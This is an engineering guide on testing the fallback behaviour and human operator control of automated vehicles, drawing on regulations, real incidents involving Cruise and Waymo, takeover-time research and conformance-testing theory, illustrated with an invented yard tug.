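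The regulations call the outcome of a fallback a "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, an entry in a database of vehicle rules, summarizes proposed guidance on the term. The regulations specify when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how it gets there or what the end state looks like. Under the proposed guidance, the vehicle would be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and perhaps its hazard lights. Depending on the situation and the vehicle's abilities, it might stop in its lane or on the shoulder, leave the highway, or drive to the nearest parking space.

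Older documents use the term "minimal risk condition". The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) quotes SAE International, an engineering association, which defines it as a condition to which a user or an automated system may bring a vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not be completed. BSI's 2022 definition used the phrase "stable, stopped condition". The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) called the term ambiguous. "Minimal" suggests the lowest risk available, while SAE's definition requires only a reduction. "Mitigated" describes that requirement more accurately because it doesn't imply the lowest possible risk.

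The new word does not specify where a vehicle should stop. According to SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a vehicle that leaves its operating domain must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules, whether or not the system relies on a person as its fallback. But SAE's *ADS* (2026) notes that the regulation does not define an unsafe stopping location. On SAE's reading, manufacturers must report a failure to reach the condition when it was necessary, but need not report that a vehicle reached it in an unsafe place. They also need not report a conflict with other traffic during the condition on that ground alone. A vehicle that stopped on a level crossing might therefore not be counted as a failed fallback, so an assessor should ask for the locations of all stops.

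The regulations contain few ready-made tests for degraded modes. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reproduces a report in which Japan's representative explained that the regulations rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. Manufacturers must test the fallback response sufficiently. Draft guidance summarized by GlobalAutoRegs encourages them to justify their choice and number of scenarios but sets no minimum number.

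ISO's *Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) sets minimum requirements and test procedures for the two simplest manoeuvres, stopping straight ahead and stopping within the lane. This makes it a useful supplement, despite its older terminology.

Regulators are still working on gaps in the rules. In September 2026 the UK raised open questions about how to define a mitigated risk condition, how to assess its risks and what a vehicle must do after reaching one, according to papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs. In another paper, the UK identified requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching provisions for assessment. A manufacturer who tests only what the assessment chapter mentions could therefore miss some requirements.

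### Cruise: moving after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 m.

In the recall report it filed the following month with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Cruise said the collision detection software had wrongly classified the impact as lateral. The software therefore commanded the taxi to pull out of traffic when it should have remained stationary. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, found that the taxi reached 7.7 mph (12 km/h) while dragging the pedestrian. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software did not classify or track her.

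Pulling over after a minor side impact is a sensible fallback, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash. The fault was in the entry condition, because one wrong classification was enough to start the manoeuvre and the software did not first confirm that nobody was under or against the car.

Running the pull-over on a clear test track would not have exposed this. The test needs a soft dummy low on the ground in front of the car, a low-speed collision, and a wait long enough to see whether the car moves again. The tester should repeat it with the dummy at different positions along the bumper. In a further series, the tester should feed the software a false "lateral impact" signal while the dummy lies under the car. The car should stay still in every run, because the safety of the person underneath should not depend on the software classifying the collision correctly.

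Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary driving was therefore unlikely to reveal the problem in time, so someone had to think of the situation and stage it.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers in the United States, quotes the UN's February draft as requiring vehicles to remain stationary after a collision "unless directed by a road safety agent", such as a police officer. The Alliance objects that such agents may take a long time to arrive in some places. That is a fair objection, since a crashed car in a dark lane endangers others, but it is a stronger argument for quickly having a person attend the scene or view it by camera than for letting the car move off by itself. The forum amended the fallback requirements again before its June vote, so an assessor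 should take the exact wording from the final text.

The tug should therefore have no automatic manoeuvre for clearing the fire lane. After any contact, it should remain in Held until somebody has looked around and underneath it. A worker can then move it with a hand control. The yard must therefore be able to meet the five-minute attendance limit, and the tester should time how long a worker takes to arrive at night.

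### Waymo: many vehicles asking for help at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stalled in the streets. Waymo explained three days later that its vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm the decision. The vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Some vehicles waited too long for an answer and added to the congestion.

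Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. It said it would adapt them to its larger fleet and give the vehicles information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

The fallback had therefore worked for one vehicle at one dark junction. A test of a single vehicle with an operator ready to answer would have passed, however often it was repeated. A simulated power cut for the whole fleet, with the real number of remote staff and realistic response times, would have exposed the fault. The tester would measure the longest wait as well as the average. In a second run, the staff would not answer at all, to show what a vehicle does when no one responds. Waiting for confirmation is itself a mode, and like any other it needs a time limit and an exit that works without the answer.

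Such a system can saturate abruptly. Suppose the invented yard now has 20 tugs and one operator, who takes three minutes to handle each request for help. On an ordinary day, each tug sends a request about once every two hours. The operator therefore receives about ten requests an hour, which keep him busy half the time.

Then something makes every tug request help after each ten minutes of driving. With no waiting, this would produce up to 120 requests an hour, but the operator can answer only 20, so each tug gets an answer about once an hour. It drives for ten minutes, receives help for three and waits for the other 47. Nothing on any tug has broken, yet the yard has lost most of its capacity. At any moment about 16 tugs are waiting, and some of them are presumably blocking the others.

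Reducing the number of requests would help more than adding a second operator. With two operators, each tug would get an answer every half hour but still spend 17 minutes of that time waiting. If the tugs could drive for an hour between requests, one operator would have just about enough time for all 20.

Vehicles often fail independently, but fog, a power cut, a dead radio mast or a faulty software update affects all of them at once. The failure table should mark these shared failure classes, and each needs a fleet requirement, such as the maximum number of stopped tugs in any one aisle and the maximum wait for an answer. In an October 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the UK suggested that regulators consider new requirements for what an automated vehicle does when the remote support it expects is missing. The suggestion is recent, so a manufacturer that wants such a rule now will have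 to write its own.

Recovery can overload the system again. When fog lifts, all 20 tugs become ready for release within a few minutes. If they all start moving and sending video together, the wireless traffic may push the link delay above 0.33 s and send them straight into Reduced mode. The operator could release them in groups of five and wait for the delay to settle after each group. A fleet test should therefore continue until the last tug has returned to Normal and stayed there.

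## Testing whether a human operator keeps control

The invented tug relies on its operator to stop it when its own safeguards miss something and to decide when it may leave Held and drive again. Testing a fleet with slow or absent staff shows what the tugs do while nobody answers. A separate test has to show that an operator at his desk can see what is happening and change it in time.

### Controllability in TS 8200

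ISO sets two conditions for controllability in TS 8200. The system must be able to show its state to a controller well enough for the controller to control it, so a tug with a frozen video picture fails even if its brakes respond perfectly. The system must also be able to accept and execute the controller's instructions. A tug that ignores the stop command fails this condition even if it sends clear video.

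The controller can be an authorised human or another external agent, such as a traffic management program. A system can therefore be controllable in this sense even if no person can stop it. TS 8200 calls controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight, so evidence of controllability alone does not prove that people can oversee the system.

| Term in TS 8200 | Meaning | On the invented tug |
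|---|---|---|
| Control point | A part of the interface where someone can apply a control | The stop button; the remote steering lever |
| Span of control | The control points available for a particular purpose | For parking by hand: steering, drive and brakes |
| Engagement | A controller takes over a set of control points | The operator accepts the steering, and the tug confirms it |
| Disengagement | A controller releases a set of control points | The operator hands the steering back |
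| Cost of control | The resources used and the effects on the surroundings | Lost time, worn brakes, perhaps a shifted load |

In TS 8200, control is effective only if the controller uses the correct span of control, the control works as intended and its side effects are acceptable. An operator with 20 tugs on screen could easily fail the first condition by stopping tug 7 when a person is in front of tug 17. The term "span of control" can mislead, because managers use it for the number of people who report to one supervisor.

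An operator can exercise control through either a purpose-built feature, such as the stop button, or an ordinary function, such as cancelling the tug's job. Cancelling a job depends on the route planner, so if the planner has hung, the job may stay active and the tug may drive on. The tester should therefore find out which software each command passes through.

### Functional and non-functional tests

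TS 8200 has separate clauses on functional and non-functional testing of controllability. In software testing generally, a functional test checks what a system does, and a non-functional test checks how well it does it, for instance how quickly or under what load. Applied to the tug, they could look like this:

| Kind | What the tester does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Puts the tug into each of its five modes | The screen and the lamp show the correct mode |
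| Functional | Sends a stop command in every mode that allows movement | The tug reaches Held |
| Functional | Transfers the steering to the operator and back | One controller has the steering at every moment |
| Non-functional | Measures the link delay while 20 tugs send video | No more than 0.3 s |
| Non-functional | Overloads the tug's computer, then sends a stop command | The tug still stops as quickly |
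| Non-functional | Times the transfer of steering | No more than 8 s, with the tug stationary |

The overload test matters because a broken link is only one cause of an out-of-control state. TS 8200 also lists limited resources and security problems. For example, a tug whose computer is too overloaded to process its messages is out of control even though the radio works.

TS 8200 says that a transfer of control should ideally stay within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity, and should interrupt the machine and the person as little as possible. It also warns of uncertainty on both sides during the transfer. The operator may believe he has control of the steering while the tug is still waiting for his confirmation. The tester provokes this by cutting the link just after the operator accepts and before the tug confirms.

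The tug should then stay where it is and report the failed transfer. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) describes the same reaction as part of keeping a robot in a safe state. The paper collects 361 requirements for human-robot teams from 14 standards, reports and papers, and is a useful source of wording. One requires a system to notify the operator of mode changes in any safety-critical operation, and another requires alerts to reach at least two senses.

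Of those 361 requirements, 35 concern showing the system's status to the human, 11 concern overriding the system or shutting it down, and only 9 concern monitoring the human's state. A manufacturer who copies requirements from existing documents will therefore find many more about what to display to the operator than about checking whether the operator is still watching the display.

### Timing each step of oversight

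To intervene, an operator has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, decide what to do, act, and confirm that the action worked. A tester can define a start, an end and a time limit for each step. An emergency stop and a release from Held need different limits, so the table lists them separately, using invented values.

| Step | The clock stops when the operator... | Limit for an emergency stop | Limit for a release from Held |
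|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | looks at the hazard or the alarm, according to an eye tracker | 0.7 s | 10 s |
| Diagnose | names the cause correctly | 0.8 s for these three steps together | 60 s |
| Decide | says what he will do | | 20 s |
| Act | sends the command | | 10 s |
| Confirm | has checked that the tug obeyed | 1 s after the tug starts to brake | 5 s |

In an emergency, an observer cannot tell where diagnosis ends and decision begins, so diagnosis, decision and action share one time limit. The first four steps add up to the 1.5 s allowed for the operator's reaction. The remaining 0.3 s must cover both the time the picture takes to reach his screen and the time his command takes to travel back. A tester who times only the command will miss any delay in the picture, so it is safer to time the whole sequence, from when a dummy enters the tug's path to when the tug begins to slow.

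The operator should stop the tug first and investigate afterwards. The investigation can be hard when a learned component caused the problem, and Adelard expects that operators may have to act as supervisors, diagnosing the AI's pathologies from their symptoms. A bare code such as "Fault 12" would not help the operator much. Mavridou and colleagues observe that the robot has to report the type and severity of a failure for the handover to be effective. They also describe a typical division of labour in which the robot detects the failure, the human chooses the response and both carry it out.

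The tester should score releases for accuracy as well as time, because an operator who clears every alarm in 20 s may be pressing the button without looking. Some of the staged stops should have a dummy under the trailer, and the tester should judge accuracy by how often operators release the tug onto it.

### How long people take to take over

Most evidence on reaction times comes from drivers taking over from automation in cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 mean or median times from 129 studies. The times ran from a takeover request or a critical event to the moment the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Almost all the studies used simulators.

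*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, reports that mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 s across studies, with an average of 2.72 s. The range is so wide because the studies gave people very different tasks. Participants took 0.87 s on average to brake for a bright red stop sign in one study, and 19.8 s in another that gave them a 60 s countdown.

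People also tend to respond more slowly when they have more time. Earlier meta-analyses cited in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) found that each extra second of warning adds 0.2 to 0.3 s to the takeover time. Lengthening a warning from 4 s to 10 s would therefore slow the average driver by 1.2 to 1.8 s but still give the driver over 4 s more to spare.

Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they were not holding a device or doing a visual task, and when the request came as a sound or vibration rather than only as an image. Age had no consistent effect. Drivers who had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment were faster the next time. Testing an operator who has just practised ten emergency stops therefore doesn't show how he would respond to a surprise in the fourth hour of a night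 shift, so testers should report his first unannounced event separately.

A test report also needs the whole distribution of takeover times, because designing for the average ignores the slow responses that determine whether someone gets hurt. Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, and Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a higher mean also had a wider spread. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, pointed out that individuals in their meta-analysis could have been much slower than the means, and that collisions are the outliers. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites an experiment without time pressure in which takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 s.

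The simulator results may not carry over to real vehicles either. Liang and colleagues compared them with 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with mean times ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 s and averaging 1.14 s. Those drivers were probably trained and expecting trouble, which would explain some of the difference. Inconsistent definitions explain more of it, since some studies stop timing when the driver's hands touch the wheel, while others wait for a deliberate input, such as pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%.

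Takeover time does not show whether a driver took over well, because a driver can grab the wheel within a second and still swerve into the next lane. Martens and Zhang stress that their meta-analysis measured the time drivers took, not the quality of the takeover.

The studies tabulated by Liang and colleagues recommend giving drivers between 5 and 15 s to take over. Drivers needed 2.65 s on average, so the recommended times leave an average buffer of 6.0 s. These figures are rough guides at best, because researchers can recommend only durations they tested. One study tested 3, 7, 11 and 15 s and recommended 15, but nobody knows whether 20 s would have been better. If a request comes very early, drivers may also take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

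Some researchers have tried to turn such results into a safety rating. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, rates how well people can avoid harm in a hazardous situation, from C0 (best) to C3 (worst). *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes calculating the class for highly automated vehicles as min(3, T + Δ), where T is a class from 0 to 3 for how well control transfers and Δ is a penalty for behaviour that people outside the vehicle cannot predict. The proposal usefully makes both parts measurable, but a class is much coarser than a time in seconds, and the tug's requirement depends on hundredths of a second.

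### Regulation 157 and the ten seconds

UN Regulation 157, the motorway lane-keeping rule, shows how to use the driver as a fallback without depending on the driver. The system must ask the driver to take over (a "transition demand") when it reaches its limits, or if the driver leaves the seat or unfastens the belt. It keeps driving in the meantime and must escalate the warning within 4 s of the demand.

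If the driver does not respond, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally means slowing down and stopping. The car must wait at least 10 s after the demand began before starting the manoeuvre, but it may start immediately if the system or the vehicle fails severely.

The rule obliges the system to go on driving for 10 s and then to manage without the driver, although people often read it as a claim that drivers need 10 s. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the amended regulation allows, the car covers 361 m in that time, so the system has to detect a planned limit, such as the end of the motorway, well in advance. The manoeuvre is for drivers who do not respond within 10 s, though most drivers in the takeover studies would have done so.

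A test of such a system needs at least three kinds of driver: one who takes over promptly, one who never responds, and one who grabs the wheel at 9.9 s, just before the car acts. The third is the most likely to expose a moment when both the driver and the car are in control, or neither is.

The tug's emergency stop leaves no time for a transition demand. But when the tug needs someone to steer it around an obstacle, it can stop before issuing the demand. Once stopped, it is in a safe state unless it is on the fire lane, so a slow response only delays the tug.

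### The tug's operator at two speeds

Suppose a row of trailers hides a corner of the hypothetical yard, so the operator's camera shows only the next 10 m. The air is clear, so the fog monitor does not stop the tug, and a person steps out at the edge of the picture.

| | At 15 km/h | At 5 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Travel during the operator's 1.8 s | 7.5 m | 2.5 m |
| Travel while braking at 2 m/s² | 4.3 m | 0.5 m |
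| Total | 11.8 m | 3.0 m |
| Reaction time that would still suffice within 10 m | 1.1 s | 6.5 s |
| Total if the operator takes 3 s to react | 18.1 m | 5.1 m |

At 15 km/h the tug would hit the person at nearly 10 km/h, even if the operator reacted exactly as specified. At 5 km/h it would stop with 7 m to spare. The operator can therefore serve as a safeguard at this corner only at the lower speed. The tug can still stop by itself from 15 km/h in 6.4 m, but that is then the only safeguard, and the operator must not be counted as a second one in the safety case.

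The fourth row is more useful to a designer than the third. Lowering the speed from 15 to 5 km/h increases the time the operator has to react from 1.1 s, which few people could manage reliably, to 6.5 s, more than twice the average takeover time in the simulator studies. The tug has to slow down automatically before the corner, for instance by using a map of the yard, because by the time the operator sees the danger it is too late to ask for a lower speed.

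On open ground, the tug must stop within 12 m of a hazard appearing. At 15 km/h, this leaves the operator 1.54 s to react, 0.04 s more than the 1.5 s in the specification. If 1.5 s is his median reaction time, he will be slower than that in half of all cases and miss the 12 m limit in nearly as many. The manufacturer therefore has to say what the 1.5 s stands for. It is plausible as a limit that an alert operator with his hand on the button usually meets, but not as one that every operator always meets.

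### Agreeing with a wrong display

An operator who reacts quickly can still fail to act when the system wrongly indicates that all is well. This can result from automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. The clearest recent measurements of this bias come from medicine.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with advice that supposedly came from an AI system. The experimenters had made up the advice and made it wrong for 12 of the images. The least experienced readers classified about 80% of the images correctly when the advice was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. The drop was smaller among the most experienced readers, from 82% to 46%, although that group had only five members.

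Training does not seem to remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 physicians who had all taken a course on using AI. They were randomly assigned to receive either sound advice from a language model or advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Physicians given sound advice scored about 85%, and those given the flawed advice scored about 73%. Because both groups received advice, the trial measures the harm from the errors but not whether the advice is useful overall.

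The design of these trials transfers easily from reading mammograms to watching a freight yard, although the tasks are very different and the size of the effect will differ too. The tug's screen labels each object. In half of the staged events, the tester shows the operator a crouching dummy with the label "pallets", and in the other half the same picture without a label. If operators stop the tug later or less often when they see the label, the display is weakening the safeguard it was meant to support.

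The operator is supposed to independently catch misperceptions that produce no warning, and he cannot do this if he mainly looks at the recognition model's labels. It might be better to show him the plain video by default and the labels on request.

### One operator and several machines

Researchers who study robot teams estimate how many machines one person can handle by dividing neglect time by interaction time and adding one. Neglect time is how long a machine can work without attention, and interaction time is how long each intervention takes. If each of the invented tugs runs for 120 minutes between requests and each request takes three minutes, one operator could handle 41 tugs.

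This assumes that the tugs need help one at a time and that the operator understands each situation at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, simulated one person managing several unmanned aircraft. Including the time that aircraft spent waiting lowered their estimates of capacity by up to 67%. The largest share of the waiting occurred because the operator had lost track of the situation and did not realise that an aircraft needed attention. Even in a highly automated system, where the operator handled only exceptions, the estimate fell by 36%.

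For the tug, the upper limit of 41 applies to handling requests, not to emergencies. A tug that has failed to recognise a person will not send a request, so the operator must already be watching its screen. At 15 km/h he has no time to look elsewhere and can guard at most one tug. At 5 km/h, with 10 m in view, he has 6.5 s, which leaves 5 s after his reaction time of 1.5 s. If he looks at each screen for 2 s in turn, he could in theory watch three tugs, because each would go unobserved for 4 s. With four tugs, the gap would be 6 s and he would react too late.

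Even three is optimistic, because no operator scans screens at perfectly regular intervals for eight hours. A manufacturer that sells "one operator for 20 tugs" should say that this operator answers requests and is not a safeguard against collisions.

### The dispute over human oversight

Critics have long argued that people are badly suited to supervising automation. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic case in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator to supervise the automation and take over in the situations they could not solve. Operators get little practice, so their skills have faded by the time they have to take over. She also cited vigilance research reporting that even a motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little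 happens on it.

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, extended the criticism to law in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what those policies expect. He argues that such rules cause harm by creating a false sense of security and by letting agencies adopt flawed systems while shifting the blame to the employee who was supposed to catch the errors.

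The reply is that engineers can design oversight well or badly, like any other task. The takeover studies support this. People take over faster when they get sound and vibration alerts and more slowly when they are using a phone, and a manufacturer can act on both findings. Lower speeds give operators more time. Practice can help them maintain their skills, as when airline pilots rehearse engine failures in a simulator. Green's own proposal is compatible with this view. He wants agencies to show evidence that people can perform the oversight before anyone relies on it, and a conformance test of operator control should produce that evidence.

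The two sides disagree less than it seems. Bainbridge's argument is strongest where a person has to watch for a rare event and react within a second or two, a problem that changing the screen layout will do little to solve. It is weaker where the machine has stopped and an operator has several minutes to work out why. For the tug, this suggests relying on the operator for releases and low-speed stops, and on the laser and its program for emergency braking at 15 km/h. Article 14 of the AI Act does not make this distinction, so the manufacturer has to make it in the requirements.

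Vigilance is also the hardest thing to test, because an operator who knows he is in a trial will pay more attention than he does on a normal shift. Unannounced test events during normal shifts give better evidence, provided that he has agreed to such events in general and no real person is near the tug.

### Why a working stop button is not enough

In the usual demonstration of a stop button, an engineer drives a tug across an empty yard and presses the button, and the tug stops. This shows that the command reaches the tug and the brakes work. It doesn't show whether an operator would press the button in time during normal work, because the engineer knew when to press, was looking at the right tug and had nothing else to do.

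A trial of operator control uses the people who will do the job, at the desk where they will do it, with the telephone and the usual number of tugs. Suppose ten operators each work four ordinary shifts, and during each shift a dummy appears once without warning in front of a tug moving at 15 km/h. The results, also invented, might be these:

| Result | Events |
|---|---|
| The tug stopped within 12 m | 22 |
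| The operator pressed the button too late | 13 |
| The operator stopped the wrong tug | 2 |
| The operator did not press the button | 3 |

To test whether an operator keeps control, the tester disables the tug's automatic braking, which would otherwise hide every late reaction. The dummy has to be soft enough for the tug to hit it without damage. The operators kept control in 22 of 40 events, although the button worked all 37 times that somebody pressed it.

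The 18 failures need different remedies. Larger numbers on the screen might prevent operators from stopping the wrong tug. A lower speed would turn many of the late presses into successes. The recordings of the three events in which nobody pressed the button need closer review. If the operator was on the telephone, someone else has to take the calls, but the display is at fault if he was looking straight at the dummy under a label that read "pallets".

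Software agents can need the same kind of trial, with the people who will supervise them.

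## Setting pass and fail criteria and the number of test runs

In the invented trial of operator control, the operators stopped the tug in time in 22 of 40 events. The requirement that the operator "shall be able to stop the tug within 12 m" does not specify whether that is enough. It could be read strictly, as requiring every stop to be in time, or generously, as requiring only one. The manufacturer and the tester have to agree on a tolerated failure rate and a number of runs before testing starts, while neither knows which figures would suit them.

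### Rewriting "shall fail safely"

The requirement "The tug shall fail safely in fog" becomes testable once it includes a trigger, a reaction, a time limit, a tolerated failure rate, and the confidence with which the test must show that rate. For this hypothetical tug, it helps to write separate requirements for the monitor that detects the fog and the fallback that stops the tug.

| Element | Fog monitor | Fallback |
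|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Visibility falls below 20 m while the tug is driving | The monitor sends a stop command |
| Reaction | A stop command | The tug stands still in Held, with the parking brake on |
| Time limit | 2 s | 4 s |
| Tolerated failure rate | 1% of events | 0.5% of commands |
| Confidence | 95% | 95% |

A reaction after the time limit counts as a failure. The 95% confidence level means that a tug that fails at the tolerated rate or more often must have at most a 5% chance of passing the test.

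The tolerated failure rate should depend on the possible harm, and existing standards give a rough guide. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) reports that the general functional safety standard IEC 61508 tolerates between one failure in 10 uses and one in 10,000 for equipment that people seldom need. Aviation standards range from one failure in 1,000 hours to one in a billion. The unit matters as much as the number, and it makes more sense to count events, such as a bank of fog or a person in the tug's path, than individual pictures. If every wrongly classified picture counted as a failure, a camera system that processes ten pictures a second would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to fail only once in 1,000 hours.

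A tolerated failure rate for software has meaning only for a stated operating domain, because it describes how often situations there trigger an error. In the yard, the weather and the people make those situations random. Some engineers reject failure rates for software altogether. Lohn quotes a warning in the aviation software standard DO-178C that the likelihood of a software error cannot be quantified in the way that random hardware failures are. This is true of the error itself, since a program either contains it or does not.

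The tester also has to judge whole runs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a series of individually plausible decisions can together violate a safety requirement, which a prediction-accuracy score would not reveal.

### Which outputs the specification permits

Computer scientists have a precise definition of conformance for systems that react to events, called input-output conformance, or ioco. *Decomposability in Input Output Conformance Testing* (2013) credits it to Tretmans. The definition treats both the specification and the real system as state machines whose steps are either inputs, which the tester supplies, or outputs, which the system produces. A trace is a sequence of these steps. Silence, when the system produces nothing until it receives another input, also counts as an output.

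Brandán Briones, Gerhold and colleagues (2025), in *Time for Quiescence*, give the definition in this form. An implementation I conforms to a specification S if, for every trace σ that S allows,

out(I after σ) ⊆ out(S after σ)

After every trace in the specification, in other words, whatever the system does next must be among the things that the specification permits next. A small specification for the invented tug could look like this, with "?" marking inputs and "!" marking outputs:

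| State | Specified inputs | Permitted outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | ?fog leads to Fog; ?blinded leads to Blinded | Silence |
| Fog | None | !stop, leading to Held |
| Blinded | None | !slow, leading to Reduced, or !stop, leading to Held |
| Reduced | ?fog leads to Fog | Silence |
| Held | None | Silence |

A tug that always stops when its camera is blinded conforms, because it need not use every permitted output. A tug that does nothing after ?fog fails, because silence counts as an output and the specification permits only !stop. If silence did not count, a tug that never did anything would conform to every specification, which is the reason *Compositionality, Decompositionality and Refinement in Input/Output Conformance Testing* (2016) gives for counting it.

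Suppose the laser breaks and a tug drives on at 15 km/h. The tug still conforms, because the definition covers only traces that the specification allows, and none of them contains ?laser_fault. Nothing the tug does after a laser fault can therefore count as a violation. It may even ignore fog, although the specification has a row for fog, because the sequence ?laser_fault, ?fog is not in the specification either.

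More testing will not expose the problem, because a test derived from this specification never includes a laser fault. In principle, ioco tests can find every departure from the specification. But the specification may leave inputs out, even though ioco requires the real system to accept every input at any time. Under the rule in *Talking quiescence* (2012), an implementation is correct if it never gives an unexpected output when it receives only inputs that the specification allows.

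The remedy is to specify a reaction to every input in every state, which *Talking quiescence* requires of its own models. With fog, a blinded camera and a laser fault as inputs, the tug's five states need 15 entries, and the table above has three. A single default entry, "stop on any other sign", fills the other 12. Even a full table cannot cover a misperception that gives no sign, because no ?misperception input ever arrives.

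*Tests and Audit Requirements*, by Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, describes a software tool chain that generates test cases for automated vehicles from such a state machine. The tool chain has the same blind spot.

### Time-outs and tolerances

A tester cannot wait forever to establish that a tug is silent, so in practice engineers set a time-out, M, and treat the system as silent if it has produced nothing by then. Brandán Briones and colleagues justified this practice mathematically. They add a single clock to the state machine and reset it at every visible event. An output must come before the clock reaches M, and the system counts as silent at exactly M. They proved that a system conforms under ioco if and only if the version with the clock conforms under a matching timed relation, and that the tests derived from either version reach the same verdicts.

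Each reaction needs its own limit M, because the tug has 2 s to react to fog but only 0.5 s to react to a lost link. If M were 2 s for both, a tug that took 1.9 s to react to a lost link would pass, even though it would need 12.3 m to stop when only 6.5 m is permitted.

Speeds and distances need tolerances as well. *Towards an Approximate Conformance Relation for Hybrid I/O Automata* (2016) calls exact matching infeasible for physical systems, because building and measuring them always introduces small inaccuracies. In *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014) therefore compare a system's output with that of its model and allow deviations of up to τ in time and ε in value. Every point on one output curve must have a counterpart on the other within these limits.

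Suppose the tug's brakes respond 0.1 s later than in the model. The speed curve still has the right shape, so it would pass a test with a tolerance of 0.1 s. But the tug travels another 0.4 m in that time and stops after 6.8 m, outside the 6.5 m limit. It stops within the limit only if the delay is no more than about 0.02 s. Testers have to work out tolerances from the safety limit, even where the measuring equipment would justify looser ones.

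"Conformance" in this work means closeness between two systems rather than fulfilment of a stated requirement. Abbas and colleagues explain that this closeness is useful because much of what a complex system does is never specified, so a system can meet every written requirement and still behave badly in some other respect. If the real tug stays close to a model its engineers have studied, its unspecified behaviour should resemble the model's. This helps with gaps in the specification, provided the model does not have the same gaps.

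A search program varies the starting conditions and inputs to find a run in which the model and the system disagree. This is a good way to find failures, but if it finds none, the tester still has no failure rate, because the program did not pick situations in proportion to how often they occur in the yard.

### Requirements in temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for requirements about quantities that change over time, precise enough for a program to check them against a recording. It starts from comparisons such as "visibility is below 20 m" and joins them with "not", "and" and "until". Two operators built from these do most of the work: G, for "always", and F, for "eventually", each with an optional time window. The fog monitor's requirement becomes

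G (visibility < 20 m → F[0 s, 2 s] stop command)

At every moment, if visibility is below 20 m, a stop command must follow within 2 s.

A program can also calculate the robustness of a run, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it. For the formula G (distance ≤ 6.5 m), where distance is how far the tug has travelled since a dummy entered its path, the robustness is 0.1 m if the tug stops after 6.4 m and −0.4 m if it stops after 6.9 m. Testers can use this margin alongside the number of passes, because a tug that always stops with 0.1 m to spare deserves less trust than one that always has 2 m.

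Robustness in this form measures margins in value, not in time. A stop command after 1.9 s scores the same as one after 0.2 s, so the tester should record the delay separately. If a formula combines a distance with a speed, the program takes the smaller of two margins in different units, so someone has to decide how many metres are equivalent to one metre per second.

### Systems that never behave the same way twice

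Sensor noise and small differences between parts make two runs differ even when the inputs are the same. Conformance therefore has to be defined in terms of probability, and researchers disagree about which probability to compare. *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang et al., 2020) requires two systems to satisfy the same signal temporal logic (STL) formulas with approximately equal probability. One of its applications compares how quickly a conventional and a neural lane-keeping controller settle.

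Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, object that two systems could meet the definition used by Wang and colleagues while behaving completely differently. They call two systems (ε, δ)-conformant if, under the same input, the distance between their curves is at most ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The definition used by Wang and colleagues is enough for a verdict on one written requirement, but the stricter one is better for behaviour that no written requirement covers.

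It also allows a guarantee to carry over from one system to another. Suppose the first system has robustness of at least c with probability at least 1 − δ′. When Qin and colleagues measure the distance between two curves at the point where they are furthest apart, the second system has robustness of at least c − ε with probability at least 1 − δ − δ′. The proof adds the probability that the first system falls short of c to the probability that the curves lie further apart than ε.

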